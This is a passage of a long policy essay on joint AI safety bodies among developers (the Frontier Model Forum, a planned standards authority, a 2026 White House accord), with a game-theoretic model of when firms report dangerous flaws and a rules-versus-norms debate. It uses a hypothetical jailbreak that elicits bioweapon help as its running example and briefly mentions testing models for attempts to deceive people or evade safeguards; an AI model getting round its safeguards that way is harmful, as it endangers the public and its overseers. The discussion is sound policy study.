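# Agreed Rules and Learned Norms in Joint Safety Bodies Among AI Developers

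## What joint safety bodies exist and what they oblige members to do

A joint safety body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which rival AI developers evaluate models, share safety information or respond to incidents together. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the first three have since made plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. "Frontier" in these names refers to the most capable models of the day. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House under which they will meet regularly to work on safety standards. The companies' obligations are quite different under each arrangement, and they disagree about how much any such arrangement should require of them.

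All these arrangements address a developer's incentive to keep quiet when it finds a dangerous flaw that its rivals probably share. Suppose its testers discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and the model then gives real help with a biological weapon. Rival firms train similar models by similar methods, so the same wording may well work on theirs. If the developer warns them, they can fix the flaw and everyone is safer. But the developer also reveals to competitors that its product has a serious defect. If customers or the press find out, it may lose sales and reputation, and a usefully detailed description may reveal something about how it trains or guards its models. The developer alone bears this harm, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. If it patches its own model and says nothing, its product ends up safer than theirs.

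Every other developer faces the same choice when it finds a flaw of its own. All of them would gain if each warned the rest, but each gains most by staying silent while the others warn. Some will warn anyway, out of conscience or because a disaster at one laboratory would prompt regulators to crack down on all of them. The founders of a joint safety body hope to make warnings more likely than these motives alone would.

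### Basic terms

A duty, or pre-built obligation, is a requirement that members accept before the body begins work, with its checks and penalties written down. An example is a rule that members must tell the others within three days of confirming a certain kind of flaw, or pay a fine. An emergent norm is an expectation about conduct that members develop through repeated dealings, without agreeing to it in advance. For example, safety engineers at several laboratories have a norm if they routinely call one another about jailbreaks and would think badly of a colleague who withheld one.

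Monitoring is any way that members or outsiders learn whether a member did what the others expected. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a member for breaking a duty or norm. It can be anything from private criticism to fines and expulsion. The engineer who withheld the jailbreak, for example, may find that nobody calls him next time. Trust here means being willing to give a rival something it could misuse, believing that it won't. A written promise with no check or penalty is not a duty in this sense, and much of what AI developers have signed so far consists of such promises.

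*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of findings, lessons and information about threats among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Its purpose is prevention. Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering, in real time. The affected company's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work, with help from outside forensic experts or government agencies in serious cases.

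The jailbreak could lead to each of these. Information sharing would be the developer telling safety teams at other laboratories about it before anyone has misused it. Incident reporting would be the developer notifying the authority if someone uses it and the harm crosses a legal threshold. Incident response would be the developer's staff cutting off the offending account, patching the safeguard and tracing how far the damage went.

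The Frontier Model Forum separates activities such as information sharing and incident reporting because a rule that suits one can undermine another. It calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" and says it quickly loses value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. The Forum therefore warns against any scheme in which sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it, since companies would share less. It would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. For incident reporting, it wants precise definitions, because too broad a definition would produce so many minor reports that serious ones would be hard to find, and a vague one would be interpreted differently by each company, making the results impossible to compare. The Forum also points out that a mandate to report does not provide the staff or procedures to act on the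 reports.

The Forum represents companies that would have to file such reports, so its preference for voluntary channels needs independent support. Still, required reporting could plausibly discourage warnings, because a developer that expects its warning about a jailbreak to prompt an investigation has one more reason to stay silent.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When its founders launched it in July 2023, they gave it a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. The members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent the preceding year working out the scope of the sharing and the legal protections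 for it with the members' experts and lawyers. They also tested the procedure on material that members were already publishing, arranging for researchers at other firms to hear about it.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or the poisoning of training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model, together with the people and methods behind them;
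- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in offensive hacking, or through a model's acting on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the same three categories, so the scope seems unchanged since the signing.

The jailbreak in the example clearly falls within this list. The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary, however, and neither its brief nor its announcement contains a duty to disclose a given flaw by a given time. The firm limits that the Forum has published apply to the company that receives the information, which may use it only for nine listed purposes, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and the repair of weaknesses in its own systems. A rival that learns of the jailbreak may therefore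 test its own model with it or generate training examples from it to fix the weakness, but may not use it in sales material.

The agreement makes sharing less risky for a developer deciding whether to disclose a finding, because it gives some assurance about what competitors may do with the information, but it does not require anyone to share. The Forum has also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. The strength of the assurance depends on what happens to a company that breaks the limits on use, and the Forum's brief and announcements name no penalty and no one responsible for detecting violations. The signed agreement may well contain unpublished terms on both points.

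The Frontier Model Forum relies on written rules as well as trust built through practice. Its members spent a year on legal work before they began regular exchange, and they agreed in writing on the categories of information and its permitted uses. The Forum advises others to define the objectives of a sharing scheme at the outset and to decide who needs which information. Otherwise, it argues, participants receive too many low-value messages, and important warnings are missed because no one is assigned to receive them. Each member still decides whether to issue a warning. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, and it wants to bring in other frontier developers.

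### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be a stricter kind of body, but as far as anyone has confirmed, it is still a plan. The plan began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP carried by The Straits Times.

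That confirmation is the best-supported fact about the project, since the name and most of the detail come from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, The Information. Its original report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, appeared on 24 September and said the three companies planned to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the report for the technology site The Next Web and noted that the site had not independently verified it.

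The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, 李 writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government acted further. The loss of federal oversight matters for the comparison with FINRA because a self-regulator without a public agency behind it has to get its authority over members from the members themselves.

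Under the plan as 李 summarises it, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how each laboratory is to carry out its existing voluntary safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Specifying how to carry out those commitments would especially help anyone trying to hold a company to them, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to test "thoroughly" until someone has defined the test.

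In September, the organisers had still not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, what the rules of membership would be, or how to define a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, already does some model testing, though insiders doubt that it has the money and expertise to keep up (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation, and some in the industry fear that the founders could use them against competitors. The organisers did not expect the first round to include Meta or many of the developers who release their models openly.

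李 describes SAFA as having more power to enforce than the Forum, but that seems to be an intention at most, since nobody has set out what its enforcement powers are. If the developer with the jailbreak belonged to SAFA, it could not yet tell whether a flaw found by its own testers counts as an "incident", whom it would report one to, or what would happen if it didn't. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution, and doubted that such institutions solve the problem. Whether that doubt applies to SAFA will depend on whether its charter gives somebody the power to check and penalise a founding member.

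### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's report, the heads of six companies signed a one-page document with President Trump. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to put in place four layers of control:

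1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problem they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
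4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and sees to it that the company remedies what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

President Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it has no penalty, supervising agency or government certification. The companies have not agreed what qualifies an auditor, what makes one independent, which methods it should use or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Nor have they agreed what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a problem. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise found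 that nobody had announced a means of enforcement, and quoted Zuckerberg's remark to reporters that "this is a start".

The government followed up in October, when Trump put a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). The task force had adopted a charter by the middle of that month, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on deadlines. (Musk's SpaceX attended, whereas his xAI had signed the Accord.) The White House statement, as quoted in a Reuters report on CNA's site, words some undertakings more firmly than others. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the signatories "committed" to have minimum internal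 standards for those controls, while each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review its compliance with the Accord. Semafor still described the Accord as nonbinding after the meeting, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Deadlines make promises easier to monitor, even without a penalty for missing them. On 1 January, outsiders can ask whether a given company has hired an auditor, a question that would be of little use if the promise had no date. Finding out whether the auditor is any good will be much harder. The December wording also leaves unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set of standards for all six companies or standards that each company sets for itself.

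The Accord is mostly a set of parallel promises by each company about its own conduct. A signatory that finds the jailbreak should have controls that detect such flaws and a team that gets them fixed in its own model, but none of the four layers requires it to warn anyone else. The Accord is a joint arrangement because its signatories also committed to meet regularly and, in December, agreed to coordinate their efforts through the Frontier Model Forum. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*, which reports the December agreement, adds that the signatories stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

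Some of the same companies have also backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it has the support of ten AI companies and six governments. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere, pledge to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

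### The terms side by side

The table sets out the public terms of the Forum, SAFA and the Accord as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Who checks | Penalty for breach | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, agreement of March 2025 | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary sharing in three categories; use of what others share only for nine safety and security purposes | Not published in the Forum's brief or announcements | Not published in the Forum's brief or announcements | Not published in the Forum's brief or announcements |
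| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as organisers; membership rules undecided | Not published; the plan covers testing before release, incident reports, auditors and existing commitments | Undecided; outside testers and accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA itself | Not published | Not published |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee, regular meetings | Each company's own team, the auditor it hires and its board committee | None | Not published; the Accord is voluntary |

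The columns on penalties and leaving are almost empty. The rules on leaving matter as much as the rules on penalties, because a member that can leave freely can escape any fine by doing so, and damage to its reputation is then almost the only consequence left. A further question is whether a company that leaves the Forum remains bound by the limits on how it may use rivals' secrets. If it does not, then before describing a jailbreak in detail, each member has to consider how long the recipients are likely to stay.

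The membership lists also match poorly. Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three rows. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not Forum members in May, when the Forum was sharing information only among its members. The Accord's six signatories now plan to coordinate through the Forum, so unless Nvidia and xAI have joined since, they are outside the channel they helped choose. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Accord, although ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. A rule that all these companies would accept today might have to be weak.

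### Rules first, norms first, or a few rules first

The developers that run these bodies, and those that may join them, therefore have to decide whether members must agree on duties, monitoring and penalties before a body starts work, or whether trust and norms can develop through the work itself.

Those who would put rules first argue that goodwill fails when it matters most. A company will share a minor flaw out of goodwill, but it may not share one that threatens a product launch, and once such a flaw turns up, it is too late to negotiate a duty to disclose it. On this view, SAFA should not start operating until its charter fills in the empty columns of the table.

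Advocates of norms argue that nobody can yet write good rules for failures nobody has seen. If a joint body starts with the threat of penalties, they say, companies will send lawyers to its meetings instead of engineers. In their view, engineers who handle a few real incidents together learn what a useful warning looks like and whom they can rely on, and they come to expect warnings from one another.

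A proposal between these positions is for members to agree on a few rules at the start and leave everything else to experience. Those rules might include a duty to warn of the most serious flaws, limits on the use of what members learn, and a procedure for adding rules. The Forum's agreement already has the limits on use, but no published duty to warn.

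## The case for obligations agreed in advance

The case for agreeing obligations in advance starts with how competition affects well-meaning companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI companies can end up taking less care than any of them would like. Careful development takes time and money, and the largest rewards may go to whoever finishes first. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut their testing too. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all their systems are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.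 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced the same worry about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories at a June 2026 talk described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make a drug company pay for much of the harm it causes. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Penalties agreed among the developers could replace some of the missing pressure.

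Their analysis depends on the assumption that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be false, since a company that comes second can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also assume, as a kind of worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

### A reporting game

Reporting incidents has the same structure, and a small model shows when a penalty is necessary. Suppose that two developers each find a dangerous flaw in their own model every quarter, and each either reports it to the other or conceals it. A developer's payoff for the quarter depends on what both of them do:

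- T, if it conceals while its rival reports. It benefits from the rival's warning and keeps its own defect secret.
- R, if both report.
- P, if both conceal.
- S, if it reports while its rival conceals. It reveals its defect and learns nothing in return.

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. If the developers face this choice only once, then whatever one does, the other does better by concealing, because T > R and P > S. Trust doesn't help, since even a developer that is certain its rival will report does better by concealing.

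If they face the choice every quarter, their later payoffs give them a reason to report. Suppose both start by reporting. When a developer conceals a flaw, somebody discovers it with probability q. If so, the developer pays a fine F, cooperation ends for good, and both get P in every later quarter. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a developer values the next quarter relative to the present one. At δ = 0.6, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 6 today.

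A developer that always reports gets R now and R in every quarter after that. The later payoffs are worth δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which adds up to δR/(1 − δ).

If the developer instead conceals one flaw and then goes back to reporting, it gets T now. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out, and its later payoffs are the same as before. With probability q it pays F, and its later payoffs are worth only δP/(1 − δ). Concealing therefore gains it T − R immediately and costs it, on average, q[F + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)]. Reporting pays if the cost is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the condition:

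q[δ(R − P) + (1 − δ)F] ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)

The first term in the square brackets is the loss of future cooperation and the second is the fine. Since q multiplies both, neither has much effect on a developer that expects its concealment to go undetected. If a developer can't gain by concealing once, it can't gain by concealing repeatedly, because it faces the same comparison every quarter.

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition without a fine simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). (S can be anything below 1. It doesn't appear in the condition because each developer expects the other to report.) So δ has to be at least 0.5 if every breach comes to light, and at least 0.8 if only one in four does. A developer with δ = 0.6 would report without a fine in the first case and conceal in the second. When q = 0.25, the fine has to be at least 5 to make that developer report, which is two and a half times what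 it gains by concealing. When q = 0.5, a fine of 1 is enough.

The table gives the smallest fine that makes reporting pay for these and some other values.

| Chance of discovery (q) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 17 | 19.5 |

Where the table shows zero, the developers need no fine. Firms that care about the future and can see what the others are doing will report because they want to keep receiving warnings, which is roughly what advocates of norms expect. The case for a fine agreed in advance is strongest in the lower right of the table, where firms are impatient and breaches are hard to spot.

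Better monitoring can also greatly reduce the punishment needed. At δ = 0.6, raising the chance of discovery from one in four to one in two lowers the necessary fine from 5 to 1. If a unit in this model were worth $100 million, the fine would fall from $500 million to $100 million, and companies are much more likely to agree to the smaller sum.

The chance of discovery depends largely on whether developers let others look. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while people are using them. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, but that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too capable. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them, so the exact count matters less than the dependence on cooperation. A developer with a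 flaw to hide has a strong reason to refuse access, so members would do well to agree on access before any of them is in that position.

### Why a race makes reporting harder

A developer's δ depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the relationship is to still matter next quarter. Suppose it would normally value next quarter at 0.9 of this one, but sees a one-in-three chance that by then somebody will be so far ahead that the race is effectively over. Its δ is then 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. If the chance is one in two, δ falls to 0.45, and at that level the developer would conceal even if every breach came to light, unless there was also a fine.

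Askell and colleagues similarly say that very fast progress could make responsible development more like a game companies play once than one they play repeatedly, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. But speed also strengthens that incentive, because if developers release new models every few weeks, the next chance to exchange warnings comes sooner and they discount it less. Fast progress lowers δ only if a developer thinks that one of the next few rounds may be decisive.

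A large prize for the winner also raises T, because keeping a flaw secret may protect a launch that decides the race. If T rises from 5 to 7 while δ stays at 0.6, the smallest fine rises from 1 to 5 when q = 0.5, and from 5 to 13 when q = 0.25. Even if every breach is discovered, the developer now reports only if the fine is at least 1. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each then has more to gain by not cooperating.

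### What the model leaves out

In the model, every discovered breach is deliberate. In practice, a developer whose testers missed a flaw may look exactly like one that hid it. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may fail to cooperate without intending to, and that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. Permanently ending cooperation after one apparent breach would be a bad rule for a real safety body, because sooner or later a mistake would trigger it.

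It is also doubtful that the developers would carry out that threat. After a breach, both would be better off if they started reporting again. Both know this, so a developer tempted to conceal may reasonably expect its rival to relent. A fine doesn't have this weakness, but somebody has to collect it. If a member can leave the body instead of paying, F is in effect no larger than what the member would lose by leaving.

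A body with more than two members also has to decide whom to punish. If one of six developers conceals a flaw, the other five still want to warn each other, so they need a way to exclude the offender and someone with the authority to decide whether it offended. This is another reason to have a written procedure.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic about voluntary reporting. Many people at these companies care about preventing harm, and some would report a dangerous flaw even at a loss. The model also treats a fine only as a cost, but some evidence suggests that fines can make people less willing to cooperate. The payoffs are invented, so the numbers illustrate how the quantities affect one another but can't be used to set fines for a real body.

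### Authority in an emergency

Apart from its effect on incentives, agreeing on duties early lets members respond faster in an emergency. Suppose people are already using the jailbreak from the earlier example to get help with a weapon, and it works on several companies' models. The other developers need the exact wording, the records of the accounts that used it and some assurance that the proposed fix works. If the members have agreed on nothing, they first have to settle whether and how quickly the affected company must hand over its records, who may read them, and whether anybody can tell a member to suspend its model in the meantime. They would be negotiating while the misuse continued and the affected company's lawyers worried that anything it disclosed might be used in a lawsuit.

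Members can also agree more easily before an emergency because none of them knows whether it will need a rival's records or have to hand over its own, so each has some reason to want a rule that is fair to both sides. Once an emergency has started, the affected company knows that disclosure would hurt it and help its rivals.

Developers already have some experience with improvised authority. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases of new models under pressure from the Trump administration, apparently surprising other governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). In an interview for the article, Hassabis said that Google was also in talks with the government about its newest models, and that handling releases "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable in the longer term".

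The pace of development makes the problem worse. David Robinson was a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026. In an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, he said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". The Frontier Model Forum's members and staff spent a year preparing their information-sharing agreement. A negotiation of that length could span several generations of models.

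Some failures may also be too fast or too large to deal with afterwards. Askell and colleagues give the example of flash crashes, sudden market collapses caused by trading algorithms that act much faster than people can. They argue that if AI advances in sudden jumps, measures taken beforehand may work better than lawsuits and lost customers, because a court can't make a company pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets or the law doesn't yet cover the harm.

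This argument supports agreeing in advance on who may demand what, but it doesn't show that members need fines. They could agree on emergency contacts, access to records and confidentiality without penalties, and a company in trouble might well follow the procedure because it needed help. A company that would rather keep the emergency quiet is less likely to follow it, and in that case the incentives in the reporting game matter again.

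### Written terms that apply to rivals too

Companies can also sincerely disagree about what an unwritten expectation requires. Suppose everyone at the Forum's meetings accepts that members should warn each other "promptly" about serious jailbreaks. One company may take this to mean within a day of finding one. Another may think it should patch its own model first, and a third may think it needs to warn the others only after somebody has misused the flaw. The third company could then stay silent for months and believe it had done nothing wrong, while the first felt betrayed.

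Askell and colleagues observe that an unclear agreement may give the other companies no clear breach to respond to. In the reporting game, vagueness lowers q, because even a member that knows all the facts may be unable to say whether they amount to a breach. It also leads to more false accusations. A duty to warn within three days of confirming a flaw reduces both problems, but a company that wants more time can still put off "confirming" the flaw, so the members would also need to define confirmation in writing.

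Written duties may also make companies more willing to join, as long as the same duties apply to their rivals. A company that promises on its own to report every flaw risks getting S, the worst payoff, each time a rival conceals one. It can avoid most of that risk by signing a contract that takes effect only once named rivals have also signed. Askell and colleagues list this limited exposure to loss as one of the conditions that make cooperation more likely.

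In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and published a three-part plan. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied that "we will do the same". This is mixed evidence. OpenAI made its promise after a rival had made one, which fits the argument, but Anthropic didn't wait for anyone, and neither company needed a contract. However, Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three parts.

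Promises that a company makes alone may also be hard to keep while its rivals press ahead. In a letter published by his office, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded AI companies that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce, and OpenAI promised that year to halt further development in similar circumstances. Sanders accused the companies of betraying these commitments. All three promises are conditional, so a company can answer that the condition hasn't been met. A joint contract could let somebody else decide whether it has.

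If a contract takes effect only once every important rival has signed, each of them can veto it. Getting everyone to sign is hard. Google and Meta, for example, did not sign the "Paris call" of November 2026, and neither did the American and Chinese governments, as BetaKit notes. The organisers of a joint body may have to choose between starting with a few willing members, who then carry a burden that their rivals escape, and weakening the duties until everyone accepts them.

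### Who should bind whom

People who want binding duties disagree about whether the companies themselves or the state should impose them. Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, falls between the two. It suggests that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

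The body would set thresholds on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), and any model that met them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts by a model to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the testing procedure had proved effective, frontier models could be required to pass the review before deployment in the United States. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

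Hassabis therefore wants to define much of the institution in advance but make its main duty voluntary at first. This is risky by the reporting game's logic, because the companies with the most to hide can stay out during the voluntary period. But that period also gives the body time to find out whether its tests work before it can keep a product off the market. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. He doesn't say who would decide that it was necessary or what would happen to a company that refused. If the emergency argument is right, a charter should settle both points.

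Other executives welcomed the proposal. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk "a good starting point for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, among the supporters. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. But SAFA, the version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned, has no federal oversight, according to The Information. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore require either a new law or a contract that the companies agreed to enforce against themselves.

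Amodei would give the state a more direct role. He wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Sanders rejects industry standards as a substitute for law. In September he called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His bill with Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further than any other proposal in requiring rules first. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies would need a federal charter and would have to give the regulator full access to their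 systems, staff and facilities. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, but gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The same article describes a bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, stresses that it does not rely on a voluntary system.

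Robinson also wants the state involved. He told the Associated Press that the White House Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that it left the companies a lot of freedom. But he doesn't think law is enough. In an essay for The Atlantic about his resignation, quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he blamed a broken culture at OpenAI and wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He wants AI companies to adopt safety measures like those in nuclear power and aviation. His position implies that developers need both enforceable duties and people who take safety seriously when no inspector is watching.

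Two other critics in the Associated Press report question whether companies can police themselves. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the nonprofit AI Now, said that self-regulation had consistently failed even to make AI companies obey existing law. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, warned that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators, whether in-house or external. If Steele is right, q in the reporting game will be low whenever the developer pays the person meant to discover the breach. A joint body could reduce this problem by collecting a fee from all its members and choosing the evaluators itself. Critics who distrust the whole industry would probably still prefer a public agency.

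### Duties of process and technical standards

The main objection to all these plans is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Askell and colleagues concede much of this. They say measuring a system's safety may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details, and that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public. A rule requiring a particular test might be useless a year later, when models can do things the test doesn't cover.

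Supporters of early obligations can reply that the objection applies mainly to technical standards, meaning rules about what a model must be able or unable to do and how to measure it. A duty of process might require a company to report a serious flaw within three days, keep the relevant records, admit inspectors and name someone who can answer an urgent call at night. A company can follow these rules without anyone knowing what next year's flaws will look like. They may be most useful when knowledge is poor, because members learn from reports and inspections what the technical standards should be.

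Under Hassabis's plan, the process for submitting models stays the same while the tests change. He expects the body to revise its tests about once a quarter at first, replacing those that have become too easy, and to develop private tests that companies can't train their models to pass. But separating submission from testing also weakens his case for a voluntary first stage. It makes sense to wait for a reliable test before blocking the release of models that fail it, whereas the body could require companies to submit models as soon as it has a rule about which ones to submit. Amodei's agency would have the opposite problem, because it could hardly block a release on its first day without a standard for deciding which releases to block.

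AI companies already seem to find duties of process easier to accept. Most of the promises in the Paris call are of this kind, and so are most of the deadlines that the White House Accord's signatories agreed to at their December meeting (listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of these promises has a known penalty, so they show only that companies will accept such duties when breaking them has little consequence.

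A duty of process can also become an empty routine. A company might admit an inspector and show her nothing important, or report so many trivial flaws that nobody notices a serious one. Any duty to report also needs a definition of what to report, which brings back a little of the technical difficulty. Members could begin with cases that hardly anyone would dispute, such as a model that breaks into another organisation's computers, or a jailbreak that gets more than one company's models to give real help with a biological weapon. They could not settle every borderline case in advance, so someone would have to decide the rest as they came up.

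## The case for norms that grow from shared experience

People who have worked together for years often settle borderline cases without a written rule. They know roughly what the others expect, they can ask when they don't, and they want to keep working together. Sociologists have studied how such expectations develop among merchants, manufacturers and parents. Anyone who wants a joint safety body to begin with cooperation instead of penalties can draw on that work, but most of it is decades old and none of it concerns AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference.

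### Social capital and closure

Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, used "social capital" to mean the features of relationships that let people or firms achieve together what they could not achieve alone. One of his examples is New York's wholesale diamond trade, where merchants let one another examine bags of stones in private. The owner had no formal protection against the other merchant swapping a good stone for a bad one, even if the stones were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The merchants lived in the same Brooklyn community, attended the same synagogues and often married into one another's families, so a merchant who cheated would lose his family and religious ties as well as his business. Coleman argued that without such ties, the merchants would have needed expensive insurance or could not have traded this way at all.

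Coleman distinguished three forms of social capital:

- Obligations are favours that people owe each other. He compared them to "credit slips" that the person who did the favour can call in later. They are worth something only if people in the group usually repay what they owe.
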